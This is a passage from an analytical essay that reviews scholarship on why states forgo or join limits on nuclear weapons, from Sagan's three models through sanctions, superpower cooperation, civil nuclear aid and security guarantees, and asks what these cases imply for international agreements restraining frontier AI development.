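Kemp's paper shows that technology no longer stops most states from building a bomb, and concludes from this that their motives must. It does not examine the causes of their restraint, but Kemp suggests some in the MIT News interview. Most states seem content to be able to build a weapon if they ever need one. Many also value their economic and security ties with the United States more than a bomb they have no pressing use for, and many see forgoing it as part of being a responsible country.

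Sagan sorts explanations based on motives into three models. Under the *security model*, a state builds the bomb when it faces a serious military threat that it cannot meet in another way. A strong state responds to a nuclear rival by building its own weapon, while a weak one finds an ally that promises to retaliate on its behalf. Each new arsenal then threatens another state, so under this model the American bomb led to the Soviet one, China armed against both powers, India against China, and Pakistan against India. Most American policymakers and scholars thought the model explained nearly all proliferation, and Sagan wrote to challenge them.

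In the *domestic politics model*, the bomb is a tool in internal contests, useful to scientists who want budgets, officers who want a mission or politicians who want votes. In the *norms model*, building or renouncing the bomb expresses a state's view of what kind of country it is. Sagan finds that each model explains some cases well and others badly, and that their remedies for proliferation conflict. For example, an American promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons reassures that ally but weakens the norm that they are illegitimate.

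Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) gives the domestic account an economic basis. Comparing East Asia with the Middle East, Solingen argues that governments whose survival depends on trade and foreign investment avoid the bomb, because the sanctions and alarm it brings would hurt their own supporters. Governments that rely on protected industries and self-sufficiency have less to lose. This helps explain why Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not build the bomb despite being in a dangerous region, although all three also had American protection.

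Hymans looks instead at individual leaders. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), he argues that few states try to build the bomb because most leaders are unwilling to take so momentous a step. The exceptions are mainly "oppositional nationalists", rare leaders who combine fear of a particular enemy with great pride in their own nation.

Any of the three models could explain why Sweden decided against building a bomb, which shows how hard it is to choose among them. Sweden began weapons research soon after 1945 and planned reactors that could run on Swedish uranium and supply plutonium. In 1954 its supreme commander publicly called for a bomb. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's federation was firmly opposed. The government put off a decision for years before signing the NPT in 1968. By then the armed forces preferred to spend the money on conventional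 weapons, many officers expected American help in a war despite Sweden's neutrality, and Swedish diplomats had made disarmament a national cause.

South Africa got further. It completed six weapons between 1980 and 1989 and stored them in pieces. In Sagan's account, the government planned to reveal them, and if necessary test one over the ocean, to shock the United States into intervening if Soviet-backed forces attacked. President F. W. de Klerk later said that South Africa built the weapons because of the Soviet threat, the Cuban troops in Angola and the country's isolation, and gave them up because those dangers had faded. His explanation fits the security model, but his government was also preparing to give up white minority rule and had reason not to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress. It destroyed them before the handover and joined the NPT in 1991. South Africa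 had enriched its uranium by an expensive process of its own, without centrifuges. That high technical barrier did not stop a government that felt threatened and isolated, and the government gave up the weapons once it no longer had reasons to keep them.

### When ability creates the wish

Kemp's later work complicates his argument by linking motive to ability. In the 2025 lecture he says that seeking a bomb is a political choice that depends closely on the technology a state already has. He counts 25 weapons programmes, about 80% of which drew on civilian technology, people or facilities. Since 32 countries have nuclear power, he uses Bayes' rule to estimate the chance that such a country will eventually turn it to weapons as 0.8 × 25 / 32, or roughly 62%.

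The 80% figure is too high because it leaves out four early nuclear powers that had weapons before civilian nuclear power existed, while the 25 appears to include them. Removing the four from both gives about 53%. Kemp's list of programmes also includes countries that only wanted the option of a weapon, and some governments bought reactors because they already had that option in mind, so the arithmetic cannot show that reactors caused the interest in weapons. The lecture still makes it hard to believe that motives stay fixed while a technology gets cheaper, since a government that would never have started from nothing may reconsider once it has most of what it needs.

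### Which motives would restrain states from AI

Most of these states could forgo the bomb without giving up much else. Sweden gave up one weapon and kept its power stations, exports and air force. A cap on AI would require a larger sacrifice, for the reasons Horowitz and Kahn gave, and a government that accepted one would make that sacrifice every year. The nuclear record therefore shows that states can choose not to build what they are able to build, but it comes from a case in which they gave up little.

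Solingen's mechanism might even work in reverse for AI. Trade-dependent governments avoided the bomb because it threatened growth, but the same governments will want advanced AI because their exporters have to compete with firms that use it. They would accept a cap only if losing markets or chips by staying outside the agreement would hurt them more than the cap. They are still easy to pressure because they depend on trade, but that dependence no longer gives them a reason of their own to hold back.

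The security motives behind nuclear restraint apply only partly to AI. States gave up the bomb more readily when an ally promised to defend them with its own, and an ally could share its AI or defend a partner against an enemy's. But the partner would need that help every day and could lose it in a quarrel. Among rivals, the chain that Sagan describes could run faster with AI, because there is no test explosion to show that a rival has moved ahead. Governments would have to guess at their rivals' progress, and frightened ones would overestimate it.

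Norms against nuclear weapons could draw on the memory of Hiroshima, and Kemp hopes to strengthen them by following the example of the norms against chemical and biological weapons. There is no comparable memory or norm against AI, which governments and the public already use. Prestige may even undermine a limit. Wood and colleagues describe how international efforts to stop Iran's centrifuges helped turn them into a symbol of power in the Middle East, although many peaceful technologies are more impressive. A ban on frontier AI imposed by the countries that lead in it could have the same effect. A norm would be more likely to succeed if it condemned something narrower, such as training a system that its developers do not expect to control.

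The restraint that Hymans describes applies least well to AI. A leader has to decide to build a bomb, and most leaders shrink from that decision. AI advances through many ordinary investments, most of them by companies, and none has to feel like a drastic step. Bad management would still hold back a state that tried to train its own frontier model, but that state could download an open-weight model that someone else has trained.

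A government might decline to build a very capable AI system because it fears losing control of it. This motive has no close nuclear counterpart, because although nuclear states worry about accidents, theft and coups, a bomb has no aims of its own. A government that believed the system would probably escape its control would be foolish to build it, even with no treaty and no rival.

Such fear would have to be widely shared to work. Suppose a government gains *G* from a more capable system that stays under control, loses *L* if control fails, and puts the probability of failure at *p*. Building looks better than holding back when (1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or equivalently when *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the loss would be ten times the gain, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A government that puts the risk at 5% would then build, while one that puts it at 15% would not, even if they agreed about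 everything else. Nobody can yet measure *p* well enough to settle their disagreement.

A cautious government has less reason to hold back once it expects a rival to go ahead. If the rival's system could escape and harm everyone, holding back would give up the benefits of building and avoid only the added risk from a second system. A government could therefore be sincerely afraid and build anyway. Fear of losing control would restrain a state most reliably if every other state able to build the system shared that fear, or if the fearful states could stop the rest. The fear would also apply mainly to systems beyond the current frontier, because a state has little reason to fear copying a model its neighbours have already run safely for a year.

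## The view that powerful states decide who joins

The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) that most states support the nuclear non-proliferation regime because the United States worked for decades to get them to join. If limits on AI spread the same way, whether a state accepts them will depend less on its own opinion of the technology than on how much it relies on the governments that want the limits.

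### Matching the tool to the state

Gibbons calls the United States a *hegemon*, a state whose unmatched material power lets it create order among other states. The effort it needs to secure a state's accession, the formal act of joining a treaty, depends on how *embedded* that state is in the American-led order, meaning how closely its preferences and values match American ones. Gibbons distinguishes four levels, from highly embedded to antagonistic, and four kinds of tool, which Shaw (2022) illustrates in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*. Low-cost diplomacy might be a message from an embassy, and high-cost diplomacy a direct request from one national leader to another. An inducement, or benefit offered for accepting a limit, might be help with nuclear power. Coercion might be a threat to withhold other aid.

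The theory predicts that a highly embedded state will join fairly soon after American diplomats ask. A less embedded one needs a president's personal appeal or a material reward. An antagonistic state faces coercion, which often fails. Even a friendly government may delay joining if nobody in Washington presses it.

Gibbons tests this on four accessions. Japan, the most embedded of the four, signed the NPT in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976. Nicholas Miller, a specialist on American non-proliferation policy, notes in *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024) that the United States and Canada had implied that Japan could lose its supplies of nuclear technology if it did not ratify. Six years is slow for a close ally, and Gibbons suggests that Japan might have joined sooner if President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had shown more interest.

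Indonesia also signed in 1970 and ratified in 1979. It was a leading member of the Non-Aligned Movement, the group of states outside the Cold War blocs, and hoped to develop nuclear power. American pressure was important in its decision. Gibbons thinks a strong request from Nixon, whose administration was close to Indonesia's, could plausibly have produced the same result earlier.

Egypt signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but, with Israel still outside it, did not ratify until 1981. By then Egypt had moved from the Soviet to the American side, made peace with Israel and begun looking for foreign reactors. The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with it a few months later. Gibbons attributes the ratification more to American influence than to Egypt's security worries or its complaints that the treaty was unfair. That influence had limits, since the United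 States later failed to persuade Egypt to accept the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections.

Cuba refused to join the treaty for more than thirty years. In May 2002 John Bolton, a State Department official, accused it of having a biological weapons programme, at a time when the United States was threatening Iraq over similar accusations. Cuba announced in September that it would join, and did so in November. Gibbons infers that it joined because it feared an attack. Tom Sauer, another reviewer in the roundtable, finds no clear evidence for this and points out that Cuba was short of energy and was considering nuclear power. Gibbons replies that a government is unlikely to record that it gave in to an old enemy. Cuba also joined several agreements at once, waived an exemption that would have kept inspectors away, and held civil-defence drills over the following months.

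The circumstantial case is reasonable, but it doesn't show that threats reliably bring enemies into a treaty. The United States was also threatening North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003.

### How much of it was coercion

Gibbons describes coercion as rare. Miller finds a good deal of it in the book's own evidence, including the hints to Japan, the pressure on Indonesia, and threats to Egypt and South Africa. Miller argues that even a polite request from an American president implies that relations will suffer if the answer is no. Gibbons largely accepts the point and suggests a revised theory in which the United States coerces its friends privately and its enemies publicly. South Korea, a case mentioned in Sukin's 2023 review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, fits the revised theory better than the original. It joined the NPT in 1975, probably in part because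 the United States had threatened to withdraw military support.

Sauer counts eleven decisions in the book, which also covers the permanent extension of the NPT in 1995 and the Additional Protocol. American efforts succeeded in seven and failed in three, and the Cuban case is disputed. In 1995 the United States failed to win over Indonesia and Egypt but still got the extension, partly by persuading South Africa not to back Indonesia's demand for a ban on nuclear tests. This divided the non-aligned states. The states without nuclear weapons received no legally binding promises in return.

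Two weaknesses in the evidence probably make American influence look greater than it was. Michal Onderco observes in the roundtable that the book relies mainly on American archives and often lacks the other government's view. Embeddedness is also hard to separate from what it is meant to explain, because a state that shares American preferences may already want the treaty and might have joined without being asked.

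A powerful state can also excuse others from joining. Sauer cites the historian Avner Cohen's account of an unwritten 1969 deal in which Israel promised not to test a weapon and Nixon stopped pressing Israel to sign the NPT. The United States also eased its pressure on Pakistan after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, because it needed Pakistan's help. If the United States took the same approach to AI, it would probably make similar exceptions for partners it needed.

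### Two rivals enforcing one treaty

The Soviet Union wanted the NPT as well. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the treaty could work only because two rival superpowers enforced it together. They combine two older explanations, that the NPT was a grand bargain most states accepted because they preferred it to a world full of nuclear powers, and that it was a cartel the strong imposed on the weak. According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers had to enforce the bargain because a few states wanted the bomb regardless. But they had the means to coerce only a few states, so the treaty also needed most states to accept it willingly.

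Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, describe why the rivals found this worthwhile. The United States had learned from France, and the Soviet Union from China, that allies with their own nuclear weapons were hard to manage. Working together also let the two share the burden of enforcement. Above all, it kept each from exploiting the other's restraint. If the United States alone had restrained its allies, the Soviet Union could have gained an advantage by letting its own allies arm.

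The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in the same forum, doubts that troublesome allies were the main cause. By the 1960s Soviet missiles could reach the United States, so a war that an ally started was now far more dangerous to Americans. Nuti thinks the Soviet Union worried mostly about West Germany. The two accounts differ on what the superpowers feared, but in both, each superpower acted out of self-interest and needed little trust in the other.

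The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated extensively on non-proliferation. Alberque (2017) shows that their negotiators wrote the NPT's first two articles so that the United States could keep stationing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. According to War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, the two governments also shared sensitive intelligence on proliferation and backed each other so often that other states complained of "superpower collusion". The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group, recounts that senior officials met every six months to discuss proliferation during much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, and continued to meet after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

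In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly pressured South Africa into abandoning a nuclear test. Their pressure stopped a test that satellites could detect, but it did not stop a determined and already isolated government from building six weapons in secret.

Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

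### Threatening allies with abandonment

Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, reports Gene Gerzhoy's finding that 12 of 27 clients protected by the United States explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Gerzhoy argues that they did so because no ally can be sure its protection will last. To stop an ally's programme, the protector therefore has to threaten to leave while promising to stay if the ally complies. The threat is more effective when the ally depends more on the protector's forces.

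Gerzhoy's main case is West Germany, which promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons but stayed interested in them, even with hundreds of thousands of American troops stationed there. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* show that President Kennedy told the British that the United States would consider "hauling out" of Europe if West Germany broke its promise. Reassurance also mattered, as German interest in the bomb revived when the Johnson administration dropped its plan for a nuclear force under joint NATO control.

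West Germany's conservatives feared that signing the NPT would leave the country defenceless, and Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger never approved it. His successor, Willy Brandt, took office in October 1969, and the government signed the next month, as the National Security Archive records. American pressure had made it very difficult for West Germany to pursue a bomb, but the government signed when it did largely because of the election that brought Brandt to power.

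American troop withdrawals encouraged South Korea to seek nuclear weapons, and the threat of losing American protection helped persuade it to stop. President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme after Nixon pulled about 20,000 troops out of the country in 1971. When South Korea then tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the whole alliance. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the plant early in 1976. President Carter's plan to withdraw the remaining ground troops soon revived its interest in a bomb, and Carter eventually dropped the plan.

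Taiwan had sought the bomb since China's first test in 1964. It depended on the United States for protection and reactor fuel, and in 1976 and 1977 American officials forced it to stop its work on plutonium, which it then resumed in secret. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, defected to the United States with evidence, and the Americans made Taiwan shut down the reactor at the centre of the programme. Stopping the programme took American spies and repeated pressure as well as the NPT, to which Taiwan had belonged since 1970.

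Alexander Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance*, which covers West Germany, Japan and South Korea at length, puts less weight on military threats. According to Paul van Hooft's summary for HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, coercion mattered less than scholars assume, and an ally's economic or technological reliance on its protector did more to halt or reverse a nuclear programme. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States militarily, economically and technologically at once, so their cases don't settle which mattered more.

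### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that the American record of sanctions against nuclear programmes looks worse than it is, because it leaves out the governments deterred by the threat alone. Acts of Congress made that threat credible in the late 1970s. Governments that depended heavily on American trade or protection then had strong reason not to start a weapons programme, so the United States never had to punish them. Those that went ahead were insulated, inward-looking regimes with little to lose, and sanctions on them mostly failed.

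Miller supports this with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. Both countries had begun their programmes before the threat was credible. In a doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller explains that pressure could still stop a programme already running, but only if the state depended on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions when it started.

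This offers another explanation for the pattern Solingen found. Trade-dependent governments may have avoided the bomb to escape American punishment as well as to protect their domestic supporters. Either motive would produce the same behaviour, and most of these governments probably had both.

A credible threat might keep a country without a frontier AI developer from starting an AI programme, just as it might deter a country that has not yet begun a bomb programme. A country whose companies already train large models is harder to stop. AI programmes also have no clear starting point, so an agreement would have to penalise something definite, such as building an unregistered cluster of chips, and announce the penalty before many states had built one.

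### What the United States and China could withhold

The United States controls much of what a third state needs for AI. Together with Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, it could cut off advanced chips and the machines that make them. It could also have American companies deny that state online access to their closed models. If the state is an ally, the United States could threaten to withdraw its troops or its promise of defence, a threat that worked on West Germany.

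China could contribute most by stopping its companies from releasing open-weight models, since the best of these are Chinese. It could also refuse to sell its own AI chips, or the rare-earth metals that electronics manufacturers buy mostly from Chinese refiners. Many governments also depend on China for trade and investment.

Most of these threats would be much weaker if only the United States or only China made them. A state cut off from American models could download Chinese ones that are a few months behind, or buy access to American models if China cut it off. If both countries cut it off, it would have only the models it had already downloaded, the chips it already owned and whatever it could smuggle.

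Suppose a state gains *B* by staying outside an agreement and would lose *L* if one power cut it off, but another supplier can replace a share *r* of that loss. The threat of a cutoff works only if (1 − *r*)*L* > *B*. If *L* is 10 and *B* is 4, the threat fails once the other supplier can replace 60% or more of the loss. Suppliers can keep *r* low by acting together, but falling costs raise it every year because a state needs fewer foreign chips to reach a given capability.

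Coe and Vaynman argue that coercing more than a few states would be too great a burden for the powers, so even joint enforcement has a limit. Sagan estimated that about thirty countries could have built the bomb, and few of them wanted it. If thirty countries could train a frontier model and only three refused to sign, the United States and China could coerce them. If twenty refused, the burden would be several times greater, and would include lost sales and damaged alliances.

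Some states could also push back. In 1977 Taiwan had little that the United States needed, but the United States now depends on its chip factories. The United States would have to bargain with Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan for help in controlling supplies, so it could hardly dictate the terms on which they joined, although Taiwan and Japan still rely on it for defence.

### When the powers compete

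Cooperation among the powers is weaker than it was in 1977. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned in January 2026 that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia was eroding the non-proliferation system. When they don't cooperate, a state can play one supplier against another. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that without a cartel to regulate nuclear exports, more suppliers enter the market and compete for buyers.

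Vietnam took advantage of competition among reactor suppliers in 2014. The United States wanted a binding promise that Vietnam would not enrich uranium, in return for nuclear cooperation. Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors on easier terms, so the United States settled for a non-binding statement of intent, according to *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023). The paper counts 33 reactors that suppliers had begun building abroad since 2000, of which four were American and 19 were Chinese or Russian. Iran similarly got around American sanctions by selling oil to China, and by 2022 it was selling more there than it had in 2017, before those sanctions returned.

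Anderson and colleagues expect the United States to "pay more" for each success as its relative power declines. On one common index of military potential, its share of world power fell from 15% in 1989 to 13% in 2016, while China's rose from 11% to 23%. They add that political polarisation makes American promises less believable, because the next president may abandon a deal, as Donald Trump did with the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. This also weakens coercion, since a state has little reason to give in if the pressure may return anyway.

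Gibbons says in the roundtable that the nuclear regime needs a powerful backer, though not necessarily the United States. At a 2022 seminar that Carla Montilla reported for NTI, Gibbons said that the United States would have to work with China on future safeguards. An AI agreement would need both countries from the beginning, because China already supplies the main alternative to American models. Without Chinese help, the United States could probably still bring in its closest allies, but states that trade heavily with both powers would have little reason to accept strict limits.

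Formal cooperation might not be enough either. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, notes that statistical tests had found sanctions no more successful, and sometimes less so, when more states cooperated in imposing them. Drezner argues that this happens because members of a loose coalition resume trading with the target unless an international organisation holds them to their commitment. In a joint chip embargo, each power would want to know that the other was not secretly selling chips to the target.

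### Resentment and substitutes

Pressure can also make states more determined to escape it. Many governments, especially in poorer countries, regard the NPT as a way to keep the world divided between nuclear haves and have-nots. In 2017 a majority of UN members backed a rival treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, and the Trump administration told the treaty's members that they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw. Enforcement has also led to deaths. S. M. Amadae, another of the reviewers in Craig and colleagues' roundtable, notes that the stated aim of the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to keep Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons, and cites an estimate of hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths. Amadae objects that Gibbons never shows that the regime's benefits outweigh its harms.

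Resentment has so far done the NPT less damage than its critics expected. Gibbons found little evidence that promises of disarmament affected which states joined, and only North Korea has left. But most members did not want a bomb, so they could resent the treaty and lose nothing by obeying it. A government that resents limits on AI is likely to want the technology too, and it can respond by paying for its own chips and models, as Horowitz and Kahn expect China to do. If the United States and China cut off many countries at once, they would create a large market for any supplier that could replace them. They would keep their influence longer if they kept selling to states that comply, because fewer customers would then have reason to pay for a substitute.

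## The view that states accept limits in exchange for benefits

Benefits, like threats, can bring a reluctant state into a treaty. According to the bargain theory, a state gives up an option when it receives something worth more in return, and it keeps its word as long as breaking it would end the benefit. Defenders of the NPT often describe it as a bargain in which states give up nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament from the nuclear powers.

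A state that collects its whole reward on the day it signs has nothing left to lose afterwards, so the theory requires a continuing benefit. Suppose the benefit is worth *b* a year and the state could replace a share *r* of it from other suppliers. Let *p* be the chance that the state goes on receiving the benefit while it complies, and *q* the chance that it goes on receiving it after breaking the limit, perhaps because nobody notices. If the forbidden capability is worth *v* a year after costs, the state complies when

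(*p* − *q*)(1 − *r*)*b* > *v*.

With *b* = 10, *r* = 0.2, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.3, the left side is 4.8, which is more than an option worth 4. If the giver becomes unreliable and *p* falls to 0.6, the left side drops to 2.4 and the bargain fails, even though the benefit is unchanged.

A state with no interest in nuclear weapons also satisfies the inequality, because its *v* is zero or less, but it would have complied without the reward. Evidence for the theory has to come from states that wanted the option and gave it up for the reward.

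### Reactors in return for restraint

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which the United States would share civil nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. Hymans (2011) traces how the idea entered the IAEA's founding statute and then Article IV of the NPT. The United States gave research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries before anyone had drafted the treaty.

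For years, therefore, a state could get the reward without joining the NPT. Canada gave India a research reactor, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India used the reactor's plutonium in its 1974 nuclear test. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) describes how suppliers tightened their terms. In 1978 the United States began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of the main exporters, adopted the same rule in 1992, after most states had joined the treaty. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rules, as NTI notes, though India had nuclear weapons and had never signed the treaty. In the inequality, *q* was high for most of the treaty's history.

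Most members also never used the main reward, nuclear power. Miller counts only 31 countries with working nuclear power programmes in 2017, and several of those have nuclear weapons. Egypt was looking for foreign reactors when it ratified in 1981, but did not start building its first nuclear power station until 2022, with Russian help. The hope of reactors may have helped persuade Egypt to join, but it only weakly explains why Egypt stayed for four decades.

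Peaceful technology had more influence on states that already depended on it. Japan, which had reactors to keep running, ratified after its suppliers had implied that it could lose their technology. But Japan was a close ally that had already signed, so the prospect of losing supplies probably affected when it ratified more than whether it did. American officials had expected such leverage. According to Miller, a 1957 National Security Council report argued that American pre-eminence in civil nuclear technology would help win acceptance of safeguards.

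### Whether civil aid spreads the bomb

Help with reactors can also give a state the skills and materials for a weapon. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this on more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. The link held even for aid that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

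The IAEA itself helps states through technical cooperation projects, which are supposed to satisfy their demand for peaceful nuclear technology. *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Gartzke and Kroenig, 2014) summarises a statistical study of these projects by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow. The study found that states that received certain kinds of project were at greater risk of acquiring nuclear weapons, especially those that received help with the fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. Gartzke and Kroenig suggest that the agency consider changing or cutting back such projects. The finding is not a reason to cut the agency's work on medicine or farming.

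Neither result fully settles whether civil nuclear help or interest in a bomb came first, because a government already thinking about a bomb has good reason to ask for civil help, especially with the fuel cycle.

Miller looks only at nuclear power programmes and finds a much weaker link. The table shows the yearly chance that a country began pursuing nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2000. It counts each country once per year, and the numbers of programmes are calculated from Miller's percentages.

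| Situation in a given year | Country-years | Weapons programmes begun | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

The higher rate in the third row comes from only four cases. One is Iran, which had suspended work on its reactor by the time it started its weapons programme. After Miller allowed for wealth and industrial capacity, a power programme raised the odds of seeking a bomb by 40%, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. Miller acknowledges that these tests could miss a real but moderate effect because weapons programmes are so rare.

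Nuclear power programmes did not clearly help states to finish a bomb either. Since 1954, four of the nine states that sought a bomb while they had a power programme succeeded, as did three of the eight that sought one without a power programme. Moving North Korea alone from the second group to the first would change the success rates from 44% and 38% to 50% and 29%.

Miller's lists can also be used to check Kemp's estimate that a country with nuclear power has a 62% chance of eventually turning it to weapons. Five countries had a power programme before they sought the bomb (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan), and 28 had one and never sought it, which gives a rate of 15%. Kemp's figure is higher mainly because it includes weapons programmes in countries that did not yet have a power station.

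Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They mostly received knowledge and research equipment, and no supplier can take knowledge back. But a country that runs nuclear power stations usually needs foreign fuel. Only twelve countries make fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of them belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a country caught building a bomb could lose part of its electricity supply.

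Nuclear power programmes also attract inspectors and spies. Miller thinks a government that wants a bomb is likely better off without a power programme, and Iraq's history supports this. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq's chances of getting a bomb depended on buying a large reactor abroad, but Iraq went on to acquire enrichment technology largely in secret.

Hymans argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hold back a developing country's ability to build weapons. This fits his view that management matters more than equipment, but it can't be true everywhere, because India got the plutonium for its first nuclear test from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

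### Fuel guarantees

A country that imports reactor fuel may want its own enrichment plant as insurance, but the same plant can make material for a bomb. The IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan in October 2019 to make such plants unnecessary by guaranteeing a supply of fuel. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to power a large city for three years. A member state can buy from it only if an exceptional disruption has cut off its supply and it cannot get fuel elsewhere. The buyer must also have full safeguards in force and no safeguards problem before the agency's board. Russia and the United States keep their own reserves. According to The Times of Central Asia, donors including the United Arab Emirates have covered twenty years of the bank's estimated costs.

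No state had requested any of the bank's fuel by the time of the storage plant's latest account, in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank may still be useful, since people value insurance they never claim on, and the commercial market has mostly worked. But eligible states give up very little in return. They remain free to enrich uranium themselves, and no government is known to have abandoned an enrichment programme because of the bank. The bank also stores uranium as a chemical compound that must still be made into fuel rods, so a country that had quarrelled with most of the twelve producers of these rods might not be able to use what it bought.

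### Promises of protection

If a government wants a nuclear bomb because it is afraid, electricity is a poor substitute, and an ally's promise to defend it is a closer one. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, considers such promises perhaps the most important tool the United States used in the 1960s and 1970s to dissuade allies that were considering nuclear weapons.

Early statistical studies disagreed about whether promises of protection kept states from seeking nuclear weapons. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, used better data and examined why the earlier results conflicted. They found that states under a nuclear power's protection were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Dan Reiter, in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, found strong evidence that nuclear weapons stationed on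 an ally's territory reduce its motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do.

Lanoszka disputes the part about troops. He argues that allies judge a promise more by the soldiers on their soil than by the nuclear weapons there, because soldiers can fight a war as well as signal a willingness to fight one. South Korea's history supports his argument. The country hosted American nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but the withdrawal of American troops still led it to start a nuclear weapons programme. In 1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist proposed that the United States give his country the same nuclear protection as Japan. South Korea already had that protection, and the American ambassador was dismayed that senior people did not know it.

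One country's case cannot overturn a statistical result, but Reiter's result may partly reflect which allies agree to host nuclear weapons. Reiter points out that a threatened state may refuse the weapons for fear that hosting them will drag it into a war. The allies that accept them may be those most comfortable relying on another country.

Lanoszka's totals are weak evidence against security guarantees, even though more than half of the thirty or so states that at least considered the bomb were aligned with the United States. By the 1970s five of fourteen NATO allies had considered it, compared with one of the seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. But the United States tended to protect countries in danger, which had the most reason to want a bomb, and the Soviet Union gave its allies less freedom to choose. To judge the guarantees, we would need to know what the same countries would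 have done without protection, which Bleek and Lorber's statistics can only approximate.

South Korea is the best test of whether a guarantee changes behaviour, because its government plainly wanted nuclear weapons. According to Lind and Press (2025), it ended its weapons programme in return for American assurances of protection. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, reports that the United States also gave assurances about South Korea's nuclear industry and that the weapons effort was failing anyway. The benefit therefore worked together with the threat to remove it, a combination Gerzhoy also considers necessary in the West German case. Even then, South Korea continued to violate safeguards into the early 1980s. Lanoszka concludes that preventing an ally's interest in the bomb is easier than ending it later, which is a reason to offer guarantees early.

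A guarantee lasts only as long as the ally believes it. Dalton (2026) reports that officials, politicians and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again promoting the idea that friendly countries might have their own nuclear weapons. South Korea, Japan and Poland have not broken their promises, but their confidence in American protection has fallen, which has lowered *p*.

### Ukraine, Libya and the United Arab Emirates

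When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, although Russia kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine's parliament had declared in 1990 that the country would have no nuclear weapons, but many of its members later had doubts. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia and join the NPT. In return it received reactor fuel, American money for dismantling the arsenal, and the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. These benefits overcame Ukraine's reluctance, but it gave up weapons that it could not yet use and would have struggled to maintain.

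According to *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, American negotiators deliberately offered Ukraine "security assurances" rather than the stronger "security guarantees". An assurance is a promise not to do certain things, while a guarantee, such as NATO's, commits the giver to act. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons but did not fight, and the memorandum had not obliged them to. By then Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold, since the last ones had left the country in 1996.

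In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would surrender its chemical weapons programme and the nuclear weapons programme it had pursued in violation of the NPT. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. These rewards may not have been the main reason Libya gave up the programmes. The United States had invaded Iraq earlier in 2003, and in October a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was intercepted. Libya had also made little progress with the equipment it bought, so its nuclear programme was of doubtful value.

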